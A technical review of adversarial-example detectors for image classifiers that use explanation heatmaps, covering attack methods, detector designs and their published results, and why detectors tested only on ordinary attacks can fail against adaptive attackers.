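# Adaptive attacks on adversarial-example detectors that use explanation heatmaps

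## Adversarial examples, heatmaps and attackers who know the defence

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph, the model is a neural network that sorts images into classes, and the change is too small for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such inputs for neural networks in 2013. Some defenders modify the classifier so that small changes to an image no longer alter its prediction. Others leave the classifier as it is and add a detector, which checks each input and rejects those that look like attacks.

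A heatmap detector tries to filter out adversarial examples by checking an explanation of the model's prediction. An explanation method uses the model and the input to score each pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction, and the grid of scores is the heatmap. The detector rejects the input if the heatmap looks abnormal. Designers of these detectors assume that the attacker tried only to change the label and did not control how the heatmap changed. An attacker who knows about the detector can instead search for an image that produces both a wrong label and a normal heatmap.

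### How attackers make adversarial examples

A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong label. Both must keep the change small, and most experiments fix a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The budget is normally a bound ε on a norm, which measures how much the changed image differs from the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three norms in common use. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. For example, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms matches human perception exactly.

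The standard way to spend an L∞ budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone. In its targeted form, with target class $t$, one update is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(x^{(k)}),\,t\big)\Big)$$

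Here $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is a loss that is small when the classifier outputs $t$. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the opposite direction. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit, and the process repeats. An untargeted attack increases the loss on the true label instead. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 steps of size ε/10, which is fairly typical. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε.

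Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But the conjecture concerns the classifier's loss, and an attacker who must also evade a detector optimises a different function.

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, rather than using a fixed budget. It minimises $\|x - x_0\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x)$, where $x_0$ is the original image and $\ell$ falls as the target class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes. A binary search sets the constant $c$.

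### Heatmaps and the methods that produce them

When a classifier labels a photograph "dog", a heatmap for that prediction gives every pixel a number. In the convention described in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), red marks the pixels that raised the score for "dog" and blue marks the pixels that lowered it. If the label is right, the large numbers, positive or negative, should lie mostly on the animal. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, expect this pattern to break when an attacker has forced the label.

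In *ExAD*, Vardhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) give the example of an adversarial image that the classifier mistakes for a shirt. Its heatmap looks plainly unlike that of a real shirt. They also caution that a heatmap need not make sense to a person for a trained detector to tell whether it is normal or abnormal.

Each heatmap is computed for one class, since the pixels that count towards "dog" may count against "cat". The true label is unknown at test time, so detectors compute the heatmap for the classifier's predicted label.

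The many explanation methods give results that differ more than a newcomer might expect. Below, $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$ and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$.

The plain gradient method scores each pixel by $|\partial f_c(x)/\partial x_i|$, which measures how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in that pixel. Some authors keep the sign. Guided backpropagation is a variant that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network.

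Gradient times input multiplies the signed gradient by the pixel's value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial f_c(x)/\partial x_i$. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes this as treating the network as if it were linear. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the pixel added to the score.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, usually a black image, to the actual input:

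$$m_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The scores then add up to the difference between $f_c(x)$ and $f_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They motivate the method with a network of one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The function is flat at 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0 there, but integrated gradients gives the input a score of 1. In practice, computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

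Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score of the class and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $r_j$ among the neurons $i$ that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{\sum_{i'} w_{ji'}\,x_{i'} + b_j}\; r_j$$

In this formula $x_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ji}$ is a weight and $b_j$ is a bias. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that this version of LRP gives the same heatmap as gradient times input whenever ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity. The result does not hold for every version of LRP, such as the one Vardhan and colleagues use, which counts only positive weights in every layer except the first.

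Class activation mapping (CAM) works from the last convolutional layer, where the image has become a stack of coarse grids, or channels. It applies to networks that average each channel over all positions and feed the averages to a linear layer. If $a_k[i,j]$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $w_{k,c}$ is the linear layer's weight from that channel to class $c$, the heatmap is

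$$m_c[i,j] = \sum_k w_{k,c}\,a_k[i,j]$$

Grad-CAM replaces $w_{k,c}$ with the gradient of the class score with respect to channel $k$, averaged over positions, and sets negative totals to zero. Because it uses gradients, it does not need the special final layer. Both methods produce coarse heatmaps, which software enlarges to the size of the image.

The remaining methods alter the input and measure how the score changes. Leave-one-out sets one pixel to a baseline value, usually zero, and records the drop in the score: $f_c(x) - f_c(x_{[x_i = 0]})$. This is easy to understand but slow, because it needs one run of the network per pixel, or about 50,000 runs for a 224 by 224 image.

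SHAP scores each pixel by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. If the pixels are switched one at a time, in some order, from a baseline value to their actual values, each pixel's credit is the change in the network's score when it is switched. A pixel's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With 10,000 pixels there are too many orders to average over, so SHAP estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear model to the network's outputs on a sample of altered inputs (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022, *SoK*).

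Learned masks turn the heatmap into the solution of an optimisation problem. In the method known as MASK, one of the four that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, attack, the aim is to find the smallest part of the image whose replacement with noise destroys the prediction:

$$\min_{m}\; f_c\big(\phi(x; m)\big) + \lambda\,\|1 - m\|_1, \qquad 0 \le m \le 1$$

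Here $\phi$ keeps pixel $i$ where $m_i$ is near 1 and blends in noise where it is near 0, and the second term penalizes every pixel removed. The important pixels have low $m_i$. Optimizing a separate mask for each image takes time, so a related method, RTS, trains a second network to output the mask in a single pass.

None of these heatmaps is the single correct one. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and they regard the choice between the two methods as somewhat subjective. A detector has no true explanation to compare against, so it looks for departures from what one method normally produces on clean images.

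### Scoring detectors and comparing heatmaps

Many detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and flag those above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither is very informative without the other. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one version of ExAD flagged 89 of 9,915 correctly classified clean images, a false-positive rate of 0.90%. The detection rate also depends on which attacks are counted. Vardhan and colleagues sensibly count only the adversarial images that fooled the classifier, which can give a different rate from counting every attempt.

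The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on one classifier of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, PASA has an AUC of 0.82. With its threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, it catches 6.8% of those attacks.

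To compare two heatmaps, researchers often use the intersection-over-union (IoU) score. They first choose a cutoff and keep only the pixels above it in each map, which leaves two sets of highlighted pixels, $A$ and $B$. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

An IoU score of 1 means the highlighted regions coincide, and 0 means they do not overlap. Zhang and colleagues borrow a rule from object detection and call an adversarial image's heatmap plausible if its IoU with the original image's heatmap exceeds 0.5. This rule is looser than it sounds, since two maps with 300 highlighted pixels each pass if they share just over 200. The score also depends on the cutoff for highlighting pixels, and it measures resemblance to one particular heatmap, which is not quite the same as evading a detector.

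### What the attacker knows

How much an attacker knows about the classifier is separate from how much they know about the detector, but papers often blur the two. An ordinary attack targets only the classifier, however much the attacker knows about its weights. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the whole defence, including the detector. In a query-only attack, the attacker sees the system's outputs but not its weights or gradients. They may still know that the system uses a heatmap detector and adapt to it by sending images and observing which ones get through.

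*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) classifies attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but not its parameters, and so has to develop the attack on a substitute detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters. Other papers use the terms "black-box" and "white-box", but define them differently from one another.

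| What the attacker has | Vardhan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Bhusal and colleagues (PASA) | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's weights, no knowledge of the detector | blackbox | grey-box | white-box | zero-knowledge |
| Neither the weights nor knowledge of the detector | – | black-box | – | – |
| Classifier's weights, type of detector but not its parameters | – | – | – | limited-knowledge |
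| Full knowledge of both | whitebox | white-box | white-box | perfect-knowledge |

The term "blackbox" in the top row is the most likely to mislead. Vardhan and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the classifier's complete architecture and weights but doesn't know that a detector exists. Readers may therefore mistake a high detection rate against these attacks for success against someone with no access to the classifier's internals. "White-box" can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues use it for an attacker with full access to the classifier and the explanation method. Such an attacker knows how the heatmap is produced, but not necessarily the rule a detector would use to judge it.

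In all these threat models, the attacker changes only the inputs, at test time. The classifier, its training data, the explanation method and the detector stay as the defender built them. Attacks that poison the training data or retrain a model to produce misleading heatmaps are outside the subject of this report. The defender computes the heatmap, so the attacker can influence it only through the image.

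## How detectors turn a heatmap into an accept-or-reject decision

Every heatmap detector works in four steps. The classifier predicts a label for the input, and an explanation method computes a heatmap for that label. The detector then represents the heatmap as a set of features, which may be all the pixel scores or a single number. Finally, a rule uses those features to accept or reject the input.

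These designs are all based on the premise that a misclassified input has a heatmap unlike those of correctly classified inputs. But classifiers also misclassify some clean inputs, which no attacker has altered. If the premise is true, those inputs have unusual heatmaps too, and the detector will reject them. Some published false-positive rates, including ExAD's, leave out these rejections because they cover only correctly classified images.

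The explanation method can produce a heatmap that doesn't show the attack. When Bhusal and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD, the spread of scores in plain gradient heatmaps differed between clean and attacked images, but the spread in integrated-gradients heatmaps did not differ significantly. Reducing the heatmap to a few features also discards information, so an attacked heatmap may match a clean one on all the remaining features. Designers fit the decision rule to particular data, so it may not work on another dataset or against another attack.

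Most of the designs described here date from 2018 to 2020, and their scores are against the ordinary attacks of that time.

### Classifiers trained on clean and attacked heatmaps

The most direct method is to use a second neural network as the detector. The defender attacks their own classifier, computes heatmaps for the clean and attacked images, and trains the second network to tell them apart. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) built an early version in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*. (A different Zhang and colleagues wrote *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*.) Their heatmap is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. They add it to the image as extra channels, so a greyscale digit becomes a two-channel input, and a convolutional network labels the result clean or adversarial.

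Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacks included the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), iterative versions of it, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. On MNIST, the detector caught at least 99% of attacked images and accepted at least 99% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, both figures were between 91% and 98%, depending on the attack. The detector did worse on the ImageNet subset. Against Carlini-Wagner, it caught 84% of attacked images and wrongly rejected 11% of clean ones, though the researchers conclude that accuracy on the subset was above 90%.

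The accuracy of a detector trained this way depends heavily on which attacks its training set contains. With FGSM on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the largest of four perturbation sizes was only 58% accurate on the smallest, while one trained on the smallest was 91% accurate on the largest.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues knew that an attacker might target the detector. They had first built a simpler detector from the classifier's first-layer activations. It caught 99.0% of ordinary attacks, but a joint attack, which followed the gradients of the classifier and the detector together, fooled it almost every time. They then added the gradient heatmap and claimed that existing joint attacks do not apply to the new detector, but they report no attempt to adapt one. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) objected that the detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker can perturb the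 image to fool it and the classifier at once.

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) introduced the SHAP detector, which scores neurons instead of pixels. It computes SHAP values for the classifier's penultimate layer, whose outputs feed the final classification. The paper's CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 neurons in that layer, and each neuron gets a score for each of the ten classes, so an image's "signature" is a list of 640 numbers. A small network trained on the signatures of clean and attacked images decides whether to accept the image.

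The reasoning behind it comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that classifiers rely partly on fragile patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person. A small perturbation can change those patterns while leaving sturdier features, such as a car's wheels, mostly intact. The signature of an attacked image should then mix patterns from two classes. In one example, clean cars had five distinctive rows in their signatures. A car altered so that the classifier labeled it a cat kept two of those rows and gained part of a pattern typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues call this interpretation speculation.

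The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST against attacks including FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. Fidel and colleagues also retrained it repeatedly, each time leaving out one attack and testing on that attack alone. The AUC was nearly the same, at 0.965 and 0.973 respectively. However, they counted each combination of algorithm and norm as a separate attack, so the training set could still contain the left-out algorithm under another norm, which weakens the evidence that the detector generalizes to new attacks.

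They did not test an adaptive attacker. They leave that to future work and note that it would not be trivial, because the SHAP computation is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot simply follow its gradient.

### Measuring how widely the scores spread

A detector can also base its decision on a single number, such as how spread out the heatmap's scores are. Yang and colleagues computed leave-one-out heatmaps for CIFAR-10 images before and after a Carlini-Wagner attack, and found that the scores were usually more spread out after the attack. They conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region where many pixels can sway the prediction.

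They tried three measures of spread. One was the standard deviation. The others were the interquartile range (IQR) and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which for a heatmap $m$ are

$$\mathrm{IQR}(m) = Q_{0.75}(m) - Q_{0.25}(m)$$

$$\mathrm{MAD}(m) = \operatorname{median}_i \big|\, m_i - \operatorname{median}(m) \,\big|$$

Here $Q_{0.25}$ and $Q_{0.75}$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The IQR is the width of the middle half of the scores, and the MAD is the typical distance of a score from the median.

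A made-up example with seven pixels shows how they behave:

| | Scores, in order | IQR | MAD | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Attacked | −0.20, −0.12, −0.05, 0.01, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

In the clean heatmap, one pixel matters a lot and the rest hardly matter. The IQR is the 75th percentile minus the 25th, which here means the second-largest score minus the second-smallest. That is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 for the clean heatmap and 0.15 − (−0.12) = 0.27 for the attacked one, so a detector that rejects any IQR above 0.10 would accept the first and reject the second. The standard deviation is nearly the same for both, because the single large score in the clean heatmap inflates it. On real images all three measures did well, and Yang and colleagues chose the IQR because it is robust and slightly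 outperformed the others.

The IQR does not depend on where the scores are in the heatmap, so shuffling the pixels leaves it unchanged. An attacker can therefore pass this test with a heatmap that looks wrong, as long as its scores have the right spread.

The basic version also has trouble when the classifier is very confident in the wrong label. An attacker can arrange this by continuing to optimise after the label has changed. The output then no longer looks unstable, but Yang and colleagues expected that the hidden layers would still show signs of uncertainty. They therefore computed a heatmap for individual hidden neurons as well. If $f_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$, its leave-one-out score for pixel $i$ is

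$$m^{(n)}_i = f_n(x) - f_n\big(x_{[x_i = 0]}\big)$$

Each neuron's heatmap has its own measure of spread. A logistic regression combines these measures into one decision by taking their weighted sum and converting it to a probability. The additional heatmaps need no extra runs of the network, because every run that produces an output also produces the hidden activations. But the basic leave-one-out heatmap is still slow to compute, at 3,072 runs for a CIFAR-10 image. The regression needs attacked examples to learn its weights, so this extended detector, ML-LOO, depends on its training attacks too.

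Yang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 attacked images and 1,000 clean ones for each of six attacks: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, JSMA (which changes few pixels) and Boundary Attack (which uses only the classifier's decisions). On MNIST, the AUC was 1.000 against all six. On CIFAR-10, with a 20-layer ResNet, it ranged from 0.981 to 0.999. As with PASA, the detection rate could be low even when the AUC was high. Against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, one classifier's detector had an AUC of 0.958 but caught only 7% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

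The results were also worse when the test attacks differed from the training attacks. These figures are for the CIFAR-10 ResNet:

| Training attack | Test attack | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 98% |
| Carlini-Wagner | PGD | 0.879 | 48% |
| Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | 0.796 | 14% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed confidence | same, high confidence | 0.988 | 94% |
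| Carlini-Wagner, mixed confidence | same, mixed confidence | 0.840 | 42% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed confidence | same, low confidence | 0.711 | 21% |

The hidden layers solved the problem of very confident mistakes. But a detector trained on mixed confidence levels then missed most of the low-confidence attacks, the ones the original idea was meant to catch. ML-LOO still beat the three rival detectors that Yang and colleagues tested on mixed confidence. Their main experiments include no attack aimed at the detector itself, although they criticized the saliency-trained detector on this point.

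Bhusal and colleagues later tested simple thresholds on the spread of scores against PGD attacks. A normalised IQR worked well on MNIST, where 99.4% of the images it flagged were adversarial and it caught 93.6% of the attacks. On CIFAR-10 the MAD did better, with 99.6% and 93.5% on the same two measures. But the rules did not carry over between datasets. The MAD rule flagged images above 0.011 on MNIST but below 0.75 on CIFAR-10, and this reversal is hard to reconcile with a general law that attacks spread the scores out.

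Bhusal and colleagues add that the approach does not suit large images such as those in ImageNet. They did not run an adaptive attack, but one of the two security experts they interviewed warned that an attacker could design one to influence the distribution of scores.

### Changing the image and checking the response

Other detectors change the input slightly and observe the effect. PASA adds random noise and measures how much the prediction and the heatmap change. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the heatmap to change the input.

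The detector computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted label and overlays it on the image at a strength set by a parameter θ. The classifier then labels the combined image. On a clean image, the overlay should emphasise the object and leave the label unchanged. On an attacked image, the heatmap may highlight some other region, and the label may change. The detector rejects the input if the two labels differ.

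With the overlay alone, Ye and colleagues could catch 83.3% of FGSM attacks on a ResNet50 classifier only by making the overlay so strong that it also changed the labels of 76.3% of clean images. They therefore added two forms of what they call noise, though neither is random. One swaps the red and blue channels, and the other subtracts the average brightness. They reasoned that adversarial perturbations are delicate, so these changes would disrupt them while leaving outlines intact.

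Their results for another ImageNet classifier, VGG16, allow a comparison with and without the heatmap:

| Change made before classifying again | False-positive rate | FGSM caught | Carlini-Wagner caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap overlay only (θ = 0.1) | 5.2% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| Channel swap only | 5.2% | 70.7% | 53.6% |
| Channel swap and overlay (θ = 0.1) | 5.7% | 69.5% | 47.8% |
| Mean subtraction only | 6.3% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
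| Mean subtraction and overlay (θ = 0.1) | 6.3% | 82.8% | 69.6% |

At these settings, the colour and brightness changes account for most of the detection. Adding the heatmap to the channel swap makes detection slightly worse. Adding it to mean subtraction improves detection of Carlini-Wagner by about six percentage points and makes no difference against FGSM. Ye and colleagues say their method detects every attack they considered with over 80% accuracy, but their highest detection rate for Carlini-Wagner is 79.7%, at a setting where the detector also rejects 21.3% of clean images. They left out CIFAR-10, partly because its images are too small to give good heatmaps.

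They did not test an adaptive attacker. They note that someone who knew about the channel swap could craft the attack in a different colour space, and give this as a reason for combining the swap with the heatmap. That seems optimistic, given how little the heatmap adds in the table.

In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) compute an integrated-gradients heatmap, black out the pixels with the highest scores, and check whether the label changes. They reason that a wrong label depends on a few influential pixels, while a correct one has support across the whole object.

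On MNIST, blacking out the top 20% changed the label of 19% of clean images and of 53% to 72% of attacked ones, depending on the attack. On ImageNet, removing the top 0.4% changed the label of 33% of clean images and of 71% to 97% of attacked ones. A filter that rejects a third of clean photographs would be hard to use. The test worked best on adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that an attacker can print and place in a scene. It caught 98% to 99.7% of these attacks because most of the high scores fall on the patch itself.

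Jha and colleagues recognized that an attacker would have to fool the classifier and also make the heatmap resemble that of a clean image. They write that current attacks cannot do this, but none of the attacks they ran was designed to.

*Explanation-based Adversarial Detection with Noise Reduction*, by Su, Yang and colleagues, describes EXPLAINER, a detector that compares an image's heatmaps, rather than its labels, before and after denoising. EXPLAINER denoises the image by averaging similar patches, then calculates the Shannon entropy of each heatmap, a measure of how unpredictable the scores are. It accepts the image if the entropy falls after denoising and rejects it otherwise.

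Su and colleagues expect denoising to change a clean heatmap very little and an attacked one a lot, but this rule uses only the direction of the change, so a clean image fails if its entropy rises even slightly. They still report detection rates of 98.8% to 99.9% on MNIST against five attacks, and similar rates on ImageNet, where each image takes about 50 seconds. They describe the false-positive rate as low but give no figure for it alongside these results. They call their setting "white-box", but the attacks they list optimise only against the classifier, so these too are ordinary attacks.

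Integrated gradients separated clean from attacked images well in their experiments but had failed for Bhusal and colleagues. The two groups measured different features of the heatmap, so both findings can be right. How useful an explanation method is for detection seems to depend on which features of the heatmap the detector uses.

*Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) also compares pairs of heatmaps, in this case for network security. An intrusion detection system classifies network traffic as normal or as some type of attack, and an intruder can disguise traffic by adjusting its measured features. Maseno, Sun and Wang tested two recurrent networks, which process sequences, on traffic from ten classes. An FGSM attack cut one network's accuracy from 96.1% to 60.9% and the other's from 96.2% to 51.3%.

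They then computed SHAP scores $\phi_j$ for each of the $F$ traffic features, for both the original input $x$ and its attacked version $x'$. They measured the average change, which they call explanation drift, and the overlap between the $K$ most important features in each:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\big|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x')\big|, \qquad O_K(x) = \frac{|S_K(x) \cap S_K(x')|}{K}$$

Here $S_K$ is the set of the $K$ features with the largest absolute scores. If seven of the top ten features stay the same, for example, the overlap is 0.7. The rule flags an input if the drift is above one threshold or the overlap is below another. A logistic regression trained on several measures of drift did better than the fixed thresholds, but clean and attacked traffic were still not fully separated in larger tests.

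A serious obstacle to using this as a live filter is that both formulas need the clean version of the attacked input, which a system receiving disguised traffic does not have. EXPLAINER avoids the problem by making its own comparison image. Maseno and colleagues show that attacks which change the label also tend to disturb the explanation, but this is not the same as detecting an attack without the clean input. Their FGSM and PGD attacks target the traffic classifier and are not designed to keep the SHAP scores stable.

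### Learning what clean heatmaps look like

A defender who does not want to guess which attacks will come can train the detector on clean heatmaps alone and treat anything unfamiliar as suspicious. The usual tool is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. After training on clean heatmaps for one class, it should rebuild similar heatmaps well and unusual ones badly. With $A_c$ as the autoencoder for predicted class $c$, the rule is to reject the input if

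$$\|m - A_c(m)\|_2^2 > \tau_c$$

The left side is the reconstruction error. The defender can choose the threshold $\tau_c$ from the errors on a separate set of clean heatmaps. The 99th percentile, for example, gives a false-positive rate of about 1% on similar data.

Suppose a four-pixel heatmap for "shirt" has scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.0, and the autoencoder returns 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The summed squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The heatmap of an attacked image has scores 0.1, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the autoencoder, whose training data included no shirt heatmaps like this one, returns 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The error is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.82, so a detector with any threshold between 0.02 and 0.82 would accept the first image and reject the second.

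Training an autoencoder on clean heatmaps and rejecting any heatmap it rebuilds poorly removes the dependence on training attacks, but it adds other weaknesses. An autoencoder with too much capacity may rebuild abnormal heatmaps as well as normal ones, and one trained on too few clean examples will reject heatmaps that are merely rare. The rule also gives an attacker a clear goal, since a heatmap will pass if it resembles those of the class the model wrongly predicts. One version of ExAD uses this rule. Unlike most designers of these detectors, Vardhan and colleagues tested ExAD against an adaptive attacker.

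A detector can also set its threshold using images with harmless noise. NoiseCAM combines two relatives of Grad-CAM, one that gives each channel a single weight for the whole image and one that weights every position separately. It subtracts the second set of weights from the first, on the theory that the remainder is activity caused by the perturbation. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026) describes a test on German traffic signs, using 32-by-32-pixel images and a classifier with 90% accuracy. The threshold was the median score of images with random noise added, so half of those images scored above it.

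The results were close to chance. The detailed results show an overall accuracy of 51.8% to 52.9% across four strengths of FGSM, which the study's abstract misreports as the share of adversarial inputs identified (53%). The actual detection rate was lower and fell from 45.2% to 32.3% as the attack grew stronger. The AUC was 0.52 to 0.53. In a separate overall test it was 0.392, so the detector tended to score clean and noisy images as more suspicious than attacked ones.

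Example heatmaps suggest a reason, because the highlighted regions still followed the shape of the sign after a successful attack and were only a little fainter and more diffuse. Performance also varied by sign. Against the strongest attack, the AUC was between 0.73 and 0.76 for the best three classes, such as "no passing", but about 0.35 or less for the worst, which included "road work". The low resolution and small classifier probably contributed to the poor results, so performance might be better on larger photographs. But the premise failed for most of these attacks even though none was designed to control the heatmap. A detector that used only the classifier's confidence did far better, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.83, though it also raised many false alarms.

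## Why success on ordinary attacks does not carry over

The objective of an ordinary attack contains no term for the heatmap, so any abnormality in the heatmap is a side effect of the search. Other images within the same perturbation budget may combine a wrong label with a normal heatmap, but an ordinary attack does not search for them.

A defender who trains a detector on such attacks fits it to the side effect. Carlini and Wagner found a clear case in an MNIST detector that does not use heatmaps. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which splits images into components ordered by how much the training images vary along each. Attacked digits differed from clean ones in the last components, which consist almost entirely of border pixels. These pixels are nearly always 0 in MNIST, but ordinary attacks alter them along with the rest. An attack that left the later components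 unchanged escaped detection. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

The main question for heatmap detectors is whether an odd heatmap is an accident of the attack, like those border pixels, or an unavoidable consequence of a wrong label. A detector can score well on ordinary attacks in either case.

### Average error and worst-case error

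Let $s(x)$ be the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ its threshold. The system fails on an input $x'$ whose true label is $y$ if the classifier gets the label wrong and the detector accepts it:

$$M(x', y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x') \neq y \text{ and } s(x') \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Most evaluations choose a fixed collection of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, run them on test images and report an average:

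$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[\,M(a(x), y)\,\big]$$

An attacker who knows the defence needs only one input that works, so the relevant quantity for security is

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} M(x', y)\Big]$$

If the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$ stay within the budget, $R_{\text{worst}}$ is at least as large as $R_{\text{avg}}$, and it can be much larger. Suppose 1,000 altered versions of a photograph fool the classifier and the detector rejects 999 of them. If the test picks one version at random, the average error for that photograph is 0.1%, while the worst-case error is 100%.

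In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) treat the error on fixed attacks as a stand-in for the worst-case error, which is too hard to compute. They warn that a defence may reduce the error on those attacks without reducing the worst-case error, because inputs that cause errors still exist and the attacks merely fail to find them. They showed that this happens in practice by using gradient-free optimisers as attacks, which cut the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero.

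### A detector that catches 95% of attacks, then 9%

Suppose a detector reduces each heatmap to one number. On clean images the number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and on ordinary attacks it has mean 4 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 rejects 1% of clean images and catches about 95% of attacks. An attacker who knows the statistic now adds it to the objective and pulls the mean down:

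| Mean score of attacked images | Detection rate at threshold 2.33 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (attacker ignores the detector) | 95% | 0.998 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.76 |
| 0 (same as clean images) | 1% | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 0.24 |

An attacker can get 91% of attacks through by lowering their mean score to 1, without matching the scores of clean images. The detector still looks fairly useful by its AUC of 0.76. The defender could lower the threshold in response, but catching 95% of the new attacks would mean rejecting 74% of clean images.

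Even the attacker in the top row can evade the detector by trying repeatedly. About 4.7% of ordinary attacks score below the threshold, so an attacker who can make 15 independent attempts on the same image has a better than even chance that at least one will succeed.

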